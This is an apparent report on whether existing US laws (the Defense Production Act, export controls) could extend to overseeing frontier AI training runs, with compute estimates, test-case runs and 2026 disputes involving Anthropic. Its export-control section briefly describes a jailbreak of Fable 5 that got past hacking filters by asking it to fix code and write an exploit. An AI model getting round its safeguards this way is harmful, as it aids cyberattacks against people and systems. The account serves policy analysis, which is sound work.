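# Existing laws and review systems that could extend to oversight of frontier AI training

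## What a training run is and what overseeing one involves

Oversight of frontier AI training covers the ways a government can learn about, set terms for, or permit the development of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make these models through a training run, a continuous computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using a very large body of data. The final parameters are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, has a working model and can copy it like any other computer file.

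Few governments have a law that lets an official inspect a training run, impose conditions on it or stop it. Many have older laws on defence production, exports, emergencies, public contracts and research grants, and some of these might also allow this. In this report, a "vehicle" is any existing statute, regulation, funding rule or review body through which a government could act on AI training. How much oversight a vehicle allows depends partly on law and partly on engineering, because a rule that applies at the wrong time or to the wrong building does not cover the run.

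### From first experiments to release

Work on a frontier model starts long before the run itself. Developers train many small models to find out which data and methods work. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained that a company wants to know its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and expensive run (quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). The company also needs chips, electricity and a data centre. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research non-profit Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

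At this point, a government could act on the sale of chips, the rental of computing power or the permit for the site. It could also require developers to give notice of a planned run, since they can estimate its size before they start it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. Nobody can test the model at this stage because it does not exist yet.

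Pre-training is the first, general stage. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and a program then shifts the model's parameters, or weights, slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Engineers watch the average error, called the loss, and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. During the weeks of pre-training, an official could ask for progress reports, insist on security for the checkpoints, or require a pause once the computation passes a set amount. The loss also has some value to a regulator. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

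Post-training shapes how the raw model uses what it has learned. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. According to Kaplan, models learn at this stage to solve science problems, to write code and to be helpful and honest assistants, and pre-training loss does not depend on any of this. A government that watched only pre-training would therefore miss abilities that appear afterwards. Tests for dangerous abilities make more sense during post-training, with the option of ordering safeguards before the developer goes further. However, post-training has no natural end, because a developer can train the same base model again months later.

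The developer may then use the model internally for a long time. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the company's strongest public one. A developer can use such a model to work on the code and experiments for its successor. Laws that apply on sale or publication have no effect at this stage, which leaves inspection, security rules for the weights, and reporting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that a report might contain: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

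A developer can release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. More existing law applies to release than to any other stage, because legislatures have long regulated selling, publishing and exporting. But training is over by then, so an official who refuses permission can only limit who gets the model. The weights still exist and could still be stolen. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

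### The size of a run and the calendar

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips perform. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pre-training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Tracing the error back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters.

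Take a US company that trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens in its own data centres. This is the company run:

6 × 10^12 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

These proportions are realistic. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a budget of 10^27 FLOP would suit a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter.

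The university run is smaller. Here a public university consortium trains a model on a state-funded supercomputer, and the figures come from a real case, the Swiss model Apertus. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that their team, drawn mainly from the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS, trained 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips. The formula gives:

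6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company run is about 95 times as large as the university run. The gap matters because several AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a duty applies. The common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the university run is below both.

Total FLOP also determines how long officials have to act. Suppose the company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reaches 40% of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. They perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 174 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP before the end of day 3 and 10^26 on about day 29. If a legal duty began only when the running total reached 10^26, five-sixths of the computation would remain, and an agency that acted within a month or two could still affect the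 result.

The time available for review depends on the number of chips. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly the 10^15 FLOP per second assumed above. If its owner gave the whole site to the company run, at the same 40%, the run would cross 10^26 FLOP within two days and finish in under twelve, before a thirty-day review ended. Developers have been lengthening their runs, and training time has contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If that trend ends, they could add chips instead, which would leave less time to intervene in a run of any given size. This would not affect rules that apply before a run begins.

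The formula is least reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating those attempts takes computation that can't be calculated from the size of a dataset. An official who knew only the number of parameters and pre-training tokens would have no good way to work out how much computation went into a heavily post-trained model.

### How big real runs are

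Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that these figures count pre-training and later fine-tuning together. If a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch calculates one from the hardware and running time, or from the parameters and data. If it has neither pair of inputs, it infers the total from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this last method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

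Within that margin, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26. The highest estimate in early December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The company run is about two-thirds the size of that largest known run, which makes it large but no longer unusual. Epoch had earlier extrapolated that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027.

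Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A model can evidently reach the frontier with a fraction of the compute used in the company run, so compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for ability.

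The statement also surprised people who estimate these things carefully. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series, halved the amount of hardware in the estimate. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the figure for Claude Mythos, a larger model, was about 10^27 FLOP, which is consistent with McCandlish's "most". About half of the models that Epoch calls notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A government that relied on public information would also have to guess, which is a fairly strong argument for some kind of compulsory reporting, whatever else one thinks of oversight.

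Universities train models at a smaller scale. The Apertus team described its larger model as the first fully open model (with public data, code and weights) to combine 70 billion parameters with 15 trillion training tokens. By the formula, its training compute was less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out more than two years earlier. Training it on 4,096 chips would take about 45 days at the chip speed and utilisation assumed for the company.

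### What a government might require, and of what

Oversight takes three forms, from weakest to strongest. Under a reporting duty, the developer must give the government information, such as the size of a planned run or the results of safety tests, and may then proceed. Under a condition, the developer must meet terms such as protecting the model's weights or admitting outside testers, often in return for money, a contract or access to public computing resources. Under a licence, the developer must get permission before starting the run.

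If an agency is slow to read a report, the run goes ahead anyway. If it is slow to process a licence application, the run waits and the chips stand idle at great expense, so a licensing agency needs staff who can decide quickly and a standard by which to decide. Conditions can work without a new decision by officials, as long as someone checks compliance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a voluntary arrangement of this kind. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A government could set conditions with the same structure and add a penalty for breaking them.

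The other distinction is what a rule regulates. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of US powers published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2024, divides the field into hardware, creation and proliferation. The complete regime it describes would track and license the hardware for frontier systems, track and license their creation, and license their dissemination. An export licence for chips controls hardware, a duty to report a training run concerns creation, and a ban on publishing weights concerns proliferation.

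Only rules on creation address training directly, but the others can still influence it. Hardware controls help determine who can train a model, and a company that expects to need permission before selling a model has a reason to prepare for the examination during training. But not every control on chips or release counts as oversight of training. For example, an official could have a complete register of chip sales without knowing what the chips are computing.

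The survey concluded that the United States could not build the complete regime from its existing powers and would probably need substantial new legislation. According to the survey, the executive should not, in the vast majority of cases, create such an important licensing system without Congress. The survey identified five groups of powers as promising for parts of the regime: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. It gave a lower ranking to foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and several statutes on biological and chemical weapons.

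That verdict is a reasonable place to start, with two cautions. First, the survey deliberately included a wide range of powers and did not estimate how likely each was to survive a court challenge, because that would depend too much on how an agency used it. A high place on the survey's list therefore does not mean that a power is legally safe. Second, the "no" applies to a complete regime, and a government may want much less. It may want only to know about every company training run above a certain size, or to see test results before a model goes into internal use, and one old statute might be enough for that.

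### Four runs and four questions

Whether an existing law or review system can be used to oversee a training run depends on the run. A rule about federal grants may closely govern a university but not apply to a private company, while an export rule may do the reverse. Four hypothetical runs illustrate these differences.

| Test case | What happens | Size | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
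| Company run | A US company trains a new model in its own data centres | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | The run needs no cloud provider, public money or foreign partner |
| University run | A public university consortium trains a model on a state-funded supercomputer | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | The run is below the usual thresholds, though public bodies pay for it |
| Internal run | A company greatly strengthens an existing model by reinforcement learning and uses it only in-house | Unspecified, and hard to estimate from outside | There is no new pre-training and no release |
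| Overseas run | A foreign developer rents US-designed chips in a third country's data centre | Unspecified | The developer, the chip designer and the building can fall under three governments |

The case for extending any vehicle to any of these runs is an argument with four premises, and each answers a question.

1. Coverage: the law reaches this run, which means that its wording takes in this developer, this activity and this place.
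2. Timing: the law bites before or during training, early enough for officials to change what happens.
3. Capacity: officials can find the run and can judge what they find.
4. Legality: a court would uphold this use of the law.

If all four premises are true, the government can oversee the run through that vehicle, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a vehicle may easily satisfy the premise about coverage but fail the one about timing.

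Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. An agency that finds a gap in coverage can read an old word such as "production" or "export" broadly enough to include training a model, but each broader reading gives challengers more grounds to contest it in court. Imposing a duty earlier improves timing but makes the capacity premise harder to meet, since officials must then judge a plan instead of a model. The premises also need testing separately for a reporting duty, a condition and a licence, because a statute that clearly supports a questionnaire may not support a stronger demand such as a licence.

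The remedies differ too. More money and staff can fix a failure of capacity, and an agency can sometimes fix a failure of timing by rewriting its own regulations. But the executive cannot fix the problem alone if the statute does not cover the run or the constitution forbids the use. A gap in the statute requires a new statute, and a constitutional bar may remain even then.

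## Compelled reporting and production orders under the Defense Production Act

The US government has already used a Korean War law to make AI companies report on their training runs. Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), or DPA, to help the Truman administration direct industry towards the war effort. Later Congresses renewed it more than fifty times and widened its definition of "national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the definition now includes homeland security, energy production, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that this growth has turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. The wider definition also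 makes the Act easier to apply to AI, since a model that could help someone attack a power grid falls fairly easily within it.

The Act contains several powers, which differ a great deal in what they allow:

| Power | What the president may do | Possible use on AI training | Subject to the Act's expiry date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Demand information from any person | Reports on training runs | Yes |
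| Title I, priorities | Make a company fill certain orders before all others | First claim on computing time | Yes |
| Title I, allocation | Distribute materials, services and facilities, on conditions | Rationing of chips | Yes |
| Section 708 | Approve agreements between competitors and shield them from antitrust suits | A joint limit on the size of runs | No |
| Title III | Support production with loans, purchases and subsidies | Safety terms attached to the money | Yes |

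Title III is the least relevant part of the act for overseeing AI training. The government could write reporting or security terms into a subsidy contract, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests, but a developer that doesn't need the subsidy can refuse the terms. Recent money has gone to other industries. For example, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) covers a payment for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

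Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce risk an antitrust suit. If the president approves the agreement under section 708 of the Act, the companies have a defence for what they do to carry it out. The survey mentions shared safety standards and an agreed pace for scaling up training runs as possible subjects. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits that every developer would adopt seems to fit section 708 too. But no company has to join such an agreement, and the president can withhold approval.

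### The reporting order of 2023 and the rule that BIS proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied the information power to AI. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. (A separate part of the order, on foreign customers of US cloud providers, relied on emergency powers instead.)

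Developers had to keep the government informed about three things: their training and its security, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not name the provision it relied on, but the survey identified it as section 705 from the order's wording and later statements by Commerce. By 29 January 2024, when *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new duty, the department was demanding safety test results. It did not at first publish details of what it was asking for.

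In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs industrial surveys and export controls, proposed a permanent rule that set out the details. Every quarter, a US person or organisation would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned to carry out within six months. It would also have to notify BIS of any cluster with more than 10^20 operations per second of theoretical capacity for AI training, if the network linking the machines ran faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then send questions on the subjects covered by the order, and the recipient would have 30 days to answer.

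The advance notice was probably the most useful part. With only quarterly reports on past activity, officials would hear about the company run once or twice before it ended. If the developer used a data centre as large as Colossus 2, the run could start and finish between two reports. In either case, a duty to report plans would alert officials before the run began.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not made its proposed rule final by then, so the rule was not binding. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but Commerce still has the power to collect them because an older order, Executive Order 13603, delegates section 705 authority to it. BIS also continues to survey industry. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America. An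 administration could require training reports again without a new statute, and arguably without a new executive order.

### Whether section 705 could support permanent reports

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. It also covers inspections of records and premises, so officials could in principle check a report at the data centre. This power arguably lets the president require regular reports on training, because the government can't administer the Act without knowing what domestic industry can supply for national defence and what could endanger that supply. Frontier models are relevant to both, since the military buys them and attackers could use them. Their abilities change during training, often long before the public hears about them, so the government would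 need regular reports to keep track of them.

Most of the argument is sound, but how closely the information is connected to the Act depends on the question. Questions about computing capacity or the security of model weights have an obvious connection to defence supply, but a question about whether a chatbot gives biased answers does not. Red-team results fall in between. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks bear on homeland security, which the Act includes in its definition of national defence, while a broad survey of model behaviour would look like ordinary product regulation under a defence statute. The government would have a better case if it could name a DPA decision, such as a purchase or a priority order, that the answers would inform.

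Opponents of the 2023 order argued that the DPA is "about production… not restriction". This is a weak objection to a reporting duty, because a company that files a report can still train the model it planned to train, and section 705 exists to collect information on production. The survey calls the objection legally dubious. It would be stronger if officials used the reports to pressure companies into stopping, because the reporting duty would then function as a licence.

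A better objection is that nobody had previously used section 705 to demand reports indefinitely from a handful of companies. BIS has mostly used it for industrial base assessments, which record the condition of an industry at one time, such as its February 2022 study of supply chains for information and communications technology. As of 2024, its last assessment of the AI sector dated from 1994. In the government's favour, the statute does not limit the president to single surveys, and "by regulation" suggests continuing duties. Congress also declared in the Act's statement of policy that agencies should "continuously assess" the industrial base, but that passage is addressed to agencies responsible for defence purchasing and grants no power of its own, so it helps the government only a little. A new use of a broad power isn't unlawful just because it is new. The lack of precedent would matter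 mainly to a judge who already doubted that Congress had meant to include AI safety.

The Act does not generally require a national emergency, though other critics objected that AI does not present one. The same policy statement refers to "both peacetime and emergency conditions", and section 101(d) requires agencies to have rules for using Title I in "nonemergency conditions". Congress could add an emergency requirement, and a pending bill would do so for Title I. However, when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush remarked that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude inappropriately into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark does not bind courts, but it suggests that the 2023 order was an aggressive use of the power.

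A court would probably uphold a moderate reporting duty with a clear defence purpose. Enforcement is a more practical problem, because the maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000. A company running 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would spend that much in three minutes. Executives would worry more about the possibility of prison or a court order to comply with a subpoena. The law also keeps most of the information confidential, which gives companies a reason to cooperate but means the reports would inform officials and not outside researchers or the public.

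### The four runs under section 705

The company run is the easiest of the four. The developer is American, the run is six times the 10^26 threshold, and a duty to report plans would apply before training began. If Epoch AI's projection of about 30 such models is roughly right, there would be few reports to read. Judging them would take people who understand frontier training, and section 703 of the Act lets agency heads hire them outside the competitive civil service and pay them more.

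The choice of threshold is a bigger weakness. If revived unchanged, BIS's 2024 proposal could miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which by Anthropic's account fell below 10^26 FLOP. Even the 100,000 chips in the company run do not exceed the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, because their theoretical capacity is exactly that. Section 705 contains no compute threshold, so BIS could choose a lower one. It could also question every frontier model developer, whatever the size of its runs.

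The university run uses about one-sixteenth of the computation that would have triggered a report, and its 4,096 chips have about 4% of the threshold capacity for a cluster. If the consortium is American, the Act itself still covers it, because the Act's definition of a person includes state governments and their agencies. BIS would have to write a separate demand, and a fully open project like Apertus might have already published most of what BIS would ask for.

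Section 705 has an advantage over most other laws for the internal run because the power does not depend on sale, publication or export. The rule would be difficult to write, however, because a company could strengthen a model through a series of reinforcement learning runs, each below 10^26 operations, and a rule that counted every run separately would miss them all. BIS would need to add up the computation across runs, including what the model uses to generate its attempts, or require a report whenever tests show a large gain in ability. Otherwise, officials would depend on the company to volunteer that the runs had taken place.

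The 2024 proposal applied to US persons, so it would not cover the overseas training run. The US government also has little practical means of making a foreign developer in a third country answer a questionnaire. BIS could question the American chip designer, or the data centre's owner if that company is American. They could describe the hardware but might not know what the customer is training.

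### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Title I lets the president give companies orders. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which would have been an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting duty. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

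The legal position depends on what the government demands. Agencies regularly use priority orders for defence purchases, including software, and such an order would have put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for a service that Anthropic already sells. A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is harder to classify. The government could argue that it wants the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. BIS's regulations partly support Anthropic, because a supplier may normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

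The government might also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, which would compel a training run for a product that does not yet exist. To justify the order, the government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. Courts have also become sceptical of vast powers drawn from ambiguous statutes, and a company might have a free speech claim against being forced to train its model to express values the company rejects.

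Collecting information doesn't change a training run, and compelling supply makes a company produce or deliver something for the government. Restraining training would instead require the company to do less, and Title I contains no general power to forbid production. A president who wanted to restrain training would have to rely on powers over contracts and supplies. The broad readings that help the Pentagon would also help such a president. If "services" and "conditions" are broad enough to make a developer remove safeguards, another administration could use the same terms to require safeguards. Even an order that would fail in court could have an effect, because a company may give in to a credible threat before anyone challenges it.

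### Whether Title I could ration chips

The survey describes two ways to use Title I as a partial licensing system. BIS could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety terms, or it could order developers that did not meet them to prioritize other work over dangerous frontier models.

The Act's text can be read to allow rationing. Section 101(a) lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Section 105 gives some indirect support, because it bars the president from rationing gasoline among classes of end-users without Congress's approval, which would hardly be needed if section 101 gave no power to ration. A sceptical judge could instead read section 105 as a sign that Congress wants to decide on rationing among users itself.

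Section 101(b) is the main obstacle. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Advanced chips could meet that description. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the normal market enough to cause appreciable hardship. This second condition fits a shortage in which the army and car makers compete for the same copper. A safety scheme would withhold chips from a developer because of what it might train, even if the Pentagon had all the chips it wanted. Government lawyers could argue that national defence requires chips to go to secure developers, but that would be a very strained reading of the text.

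Past uses of the allocation power offer little guidance for overseeing AI training, because officials were directing goods to people who needed them and nobody had to meet safety terms to keep doing research. In the Korean War, the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The survey finds no use of the power since the end of the Cold War. That may be slightly too strong, because the Congressional Research Service describes emergency officials allocating scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

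The government could instead order developers to put other work first. It could do this without making the findings about scarce materials, but it would need contracts to prioritise. To keep a frontier data centre from being used for training, it would have to fill the centre with other jobs and presumably pay for them. Chip rationing would come too late to affect the company run, because the developer already owns its chips, but it would affect the next run. Title I could perhaps support short-term rationing in a real shortage, but it's a poor basis for a permanent safety licence.

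### The expiry date and the bill to narrow Title I

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has lately renewed it for months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and, in the annual defence policy law, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026), and section 2004 of that law extends the deadline to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

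Extending government funding again would not automatically extend the DPA, because the Act has its own expiry clause, which Congress has to amend separately. Heckman (2026) reported on 9 December, in *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown*, that the House had passed another stopgap and the Senate had postponed a vote on its own version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would move the funding deadline to 19 March 2027. Congress could also extend the DPA through the annual defence bill, as it did in 2025.

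These short extensions are a problem for recurring reports required under section 705. That section lets the president collect information until two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the section itself expires with most of Title VII. During a lapse, the government would rely on the two-year wording and a reluctant company would rely on the expiry clause, so a demand for a quarterly report could lead to a lawsuit. Agreements under section 708 would not face this problem, because that section is permanent.

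The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. It would also limit the president's use of Title I to national emergencies he has declared, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. At present he needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The change would make it harder to use Title I for permanent chip rationing, though the president could still meet the new condition by declaring a national emergency. The reporting power would cover the same training activity as it does now, and the maximum fine for refusing to report would be $100,000, about what half an hour of the company run costs at the same assumed chip price. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the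 Congressional Research Service. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 7688 before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

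## Export licences for AI models

Export control law gives the government a general power to forbid companies to do something, which the Defense Production Act does not. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends an item abroad or shares certain information with a foreigner in the United States. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2026 the department used these regulations to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for more than two weeks. The legal dispute over that order bears directly on whether export law could also be used during training.

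### How a transfer comes to need a licence

A company needs an export licence only if the EAR cover what it wants to share, sharing it counts as an export, and a rule requires a licence for that export.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information for developing, producing or using an item, such as the blueprint of a machine tool. Section 734.7 excludes technology and software that the owner has published, so that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, the EAR no longer apply to those weights. The exclusion protects the free exchange of information, but it is awkward for a safety regulator because a developer could avoid a licence requirement by publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

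A company exports an item when it sends it out of the United States, electronically or otherwise. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company also exports technology or source code when it releases either to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a German engineer on a work visa studies a blueprint at an American factory, the factory has exported the blueprint to Germany. US permanent residents and people with protected status do not count as foreign persons, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

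Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology or source code is "released" only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Walking past a machine tool does not count as a release if the visitor learns nothing about how to build it.

The EAR also regulate reexports from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. Handing an item from one American to another within the United States is not an export, a reexport, or an in-country transfer.

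Most licence requirements come from the Commerce Control List, which describes items in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling each. Part 744 of the EAR may still require a licence for an unlisted item because of its likely user or use, such as a missile programme. Part 744 also bars Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence bodies without a licence, even if no US item is transferred.

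BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation, which would help an official who wanted to act during a training run of a few weeks. Competitors may never see the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a public rule has often followed.

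### The short-lived control on model weights

BIS added model weights to the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited chip exports by country, created an entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry would have covered the weights from the company run. The developer would have needed a licence to copy the weights to data centres in many foreign countries, but not to train the model.

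Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the administration had no working export-control entry for model weights when it wanted to control a model a year later.

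### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that blocked help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of the filters. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

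On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which required the company to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send a letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, among them China and Russia. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

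Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The think tank R Street points out that people can sign up for such services with little more than an email address and use cheap software to disguise where they are. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

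The government and the company disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said in an interview that the export controls had followed within two hours of the refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

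Anthropic saw much less danger than the government did. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. After further tests, Anthropic reported that weaker models found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. *Who pulls the plug?*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that a company can't call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that breaking its safeguards gives an attacker nothing new. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak unlocked only abilities that other models also have, and the comparison supports that. However, Anthropic ran the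 comparison itself, and the government has not published the evidence for its view.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

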